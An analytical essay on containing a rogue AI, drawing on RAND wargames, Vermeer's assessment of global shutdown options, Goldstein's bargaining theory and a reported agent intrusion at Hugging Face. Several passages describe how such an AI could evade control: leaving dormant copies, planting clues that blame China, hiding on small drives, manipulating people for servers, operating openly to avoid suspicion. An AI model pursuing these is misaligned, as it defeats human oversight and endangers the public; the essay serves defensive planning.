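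Foreign sponsors have helped many insurgents win. A government might likewise sponsor an AI, hoping to use it against a rival. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that AI systems could also fight a civil war inside a weak state and form their own state if they won. A weak state's police might never intervene, but its electricity might often fail, and it would have few large data centres to take over.

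Insurgents have often won by outlasting a foreign army that could go home. An AI couldn't win that way, because people have nowhere else to go, but it might outlast their patience. If governments had disconnected networks and closed data centres to contain it, everyone would face disruption every day. After six months with no sign of the AI, many people would want to switch everything back on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting such measures before removing the AI would leave people facing the same threat again, since it might have left dormant copies on scattered devices.

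Human insurgents may come to resemble an opponent that holds no territory, although they will still need somewhere to sleep. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, expects future insurgencies to be global networks that fight largely through social media and the virtual world. He thinks governments are still preparing for versions of Mao Zedong's "people's war".

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

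In *Infinite Potential*, published by RAND in October 2025, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which people had to respond to an attack by an AI of this kind. Each run was a two-hour session in which 10 to 16 people played the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

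In the first of the game's two turns, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

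The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking control of factories. Many players thought an effective response might now be nearly impossible. They didn't know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could unplug them. In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to organise anything. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed.

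A scenario exercise like this shows how people make decisions. This one suggests that officials might lose time, or even prepare for the wrong war, while they worked out whom to blame. An AI that understood this could leave clues that pointed to China. The players' pessimism isn't evidence that an AI could spread worldwide, because RAND wrote that spread into the story.

A real case from July 2026 is somewhat more encouraging. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said the agents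 were its models.

The owner of a network can sometimes stop an attack before finding out who is behind it. RAND's players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Knowing the culprit matters much more to a government deciding whether to retaliate.

Hugging Face faced an intrusion into part of its systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI has changed its monitoring since the Hugging Face intrusion, and told Axios that the current system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the intrusion happened.

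### Why no country has a global off switch

The players in the second turn suggested ways to attack the AI, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In November 2025 RAND published an assessment of the most drastic ideas, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

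One measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending out pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings shield what is inside them. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack on them.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch and data can travel by many routes. One country would need help from companies and governments elsewhere, and a capable AI might find routes that people had missed. A shutdown would also deprive people of payment systems, emergency services and the communications they needed to fight back. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, and someone would still have to remove the copies already running.

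The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks such programs are relatively more likely to work, but they are highly speculative. A tightly restricted program might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but removing the restrictions might turn it into a second rogue AI. Government programs would have one important advantage, because they could be given whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could.

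The nuclear and internet options, like shelling a village, harm everyone because the government doesn't know exactly where its enemy is. Vermeer suggests that when the government does know, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would do less damage. He did not assess such local measures or attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His doubts about existing tools apply mainly to one country acting alone in a hurry, and he thinks countries that had planned together in advance could do more.

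Governments might also be able to cut off an AI's computing power without finding it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that countries would have to coordinate to put this mechanism in every cutting-edge AI chip, and that it would need protection against sophisticated attempts to get round it. Chips already sold without it would keep working.

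### Wars without borders or civilians

People might also be unable to make peace with an AI that holds no territory. Goldstein observes that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two sides are disputing resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 of that. Each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any deal that gave each more than 40.

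Such deals fail if the two sides are too optimistic. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between humans and AI, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. A deal may also fail because the AI is growing stronger, since people would have little reason to accept terms today if they expected the AI to demand better ones next year.

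Goldstein's third concern is how a war would escalate once it had started. Countries at war often stop short of doing everything they could. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought each other in Korea and did not try to conquer each other's territory. He represents this choice as a game with the following payoffs, multiplied here by ten:

| | Other side holds back | Other side fights without limits |
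|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You fight without limits | 3 | 1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets its worst outcome. If *p* is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and fighting without limits is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above 50%.

Human enemies get this confidence from focal points, also called Schelling points. Both sides can see without negotiating that a coastline is an obvious place to stop, or that not using nuclear weapons is an obvious limit. Many of these limits depend on both sides having something similar to lose. For example, one country spares the other's cities partly because its own could be attacked in return.

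An AI might have no cities, and no civilians if any copy could join the fighting. It would have less reason to avoid biological weapons, which can't hurt software. Armies usually grow weaker as they move further from home, which helps distant countries leave each other alone, but an AI on a worldwide network might have no home. Its computers might also be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing their own civilians. Goldstein fears that without limits both sides recognise, a war could escalate towards total war.

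He limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, since a much stronger AI would have little need to bargain. Within that range, he seems right that many familiar limits would not apply. There would also be no capital to capture and perhaps no leader who could surrender for every copy, as the Dutch commanders did for their army in 1940. A copy out of contact might never get the order to stop, or might not believe it.

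One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to fight over or respect. This might make a war easier to limit, but it would also give a misaligned AI a place to build power stations and factories where people couldn't easily see what it was doing. Another remedy, which he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, is a published price list, which might match each human city to a group of computers that would be destroyed if the AI destroyed the city. This would deter the AI only if it cared about losing those computers.

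### Data centres as territory

To act on a large scale, an AI would probably need large data centres and power stations. These are few compared with the places where a guerrilla can hide, and they cannot move. Their owners, electricity suppliers and neighbours know where they are.

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks took the sites offline and disrupted services such as banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region stopped working, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

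These were ordinary commercial sites, but sites built for AI have similar weaknesses. They depend on chips, storage, cooling and power systems all working together (Small Wars Journal, 2026), so an AI that relied on one would also have to guard its supply lines.

This partly answers Goldstein, because an AI that depends on data centres has something to lose, and people could threaten to destroy a site or offer to leave it alone. But an AI could keep copies elsewhere, so losing a data centre would be more like losing a province than being killed. People would also have reasons not to attack. The outages in the Emirates affected everyone who used those banks, and an AI that shared a building with hospital records and payroll systems would have some protection because an attack would disrupt those too. Cutting the power would kill fewer people than bombing the building, but somebody with access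 to the switch would have to agree.

### Surviving in hiding and ruling

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An AI could therefore survive for years on a drive in a drawer, but it would be powerless until somebody ran it.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. An AI with only some of these might survive locally. People could therefore contain it without finding every copy, as long as they kept it from using the rest of the infrastructure. Governments do something similar when they hold the cities and leave a few hundred rebels in the mountains. Containment would be tolerable if the AI stayed weak, though someone would have to keep watching for it indefinitely.

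Some people doubt that an AI in hiding would stay weak. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a LessWrong post, describes another exercise, held in Washington and based on AI 2027. After an AI went conspicuously rogue, the players unplugged all the servers internationally. But locking everything down took a few months, and by then a superintelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed at the end that it would probably find a way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

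That verdict depended on the players' opinion of what a superintelligence could do, which the exercise did not test. They had also unplugged the other AI systems that might have helped them find it. But they had reason to worry, because an AI much better than people at persuasion might need only a telephone line and someone willing to rent it a server. It would still have to get from one server to thousands, and then get control of machines that could act in the physical world. Each step would use more electricity and money and involve more people who might notice.

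The safest way for an AI to take those steps might be to operate in the open, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. Any air force could find its computers, but nobody would be looking for a reason to bomb them. If people discovered its aims too early, though, they would already know where most of those computers were.
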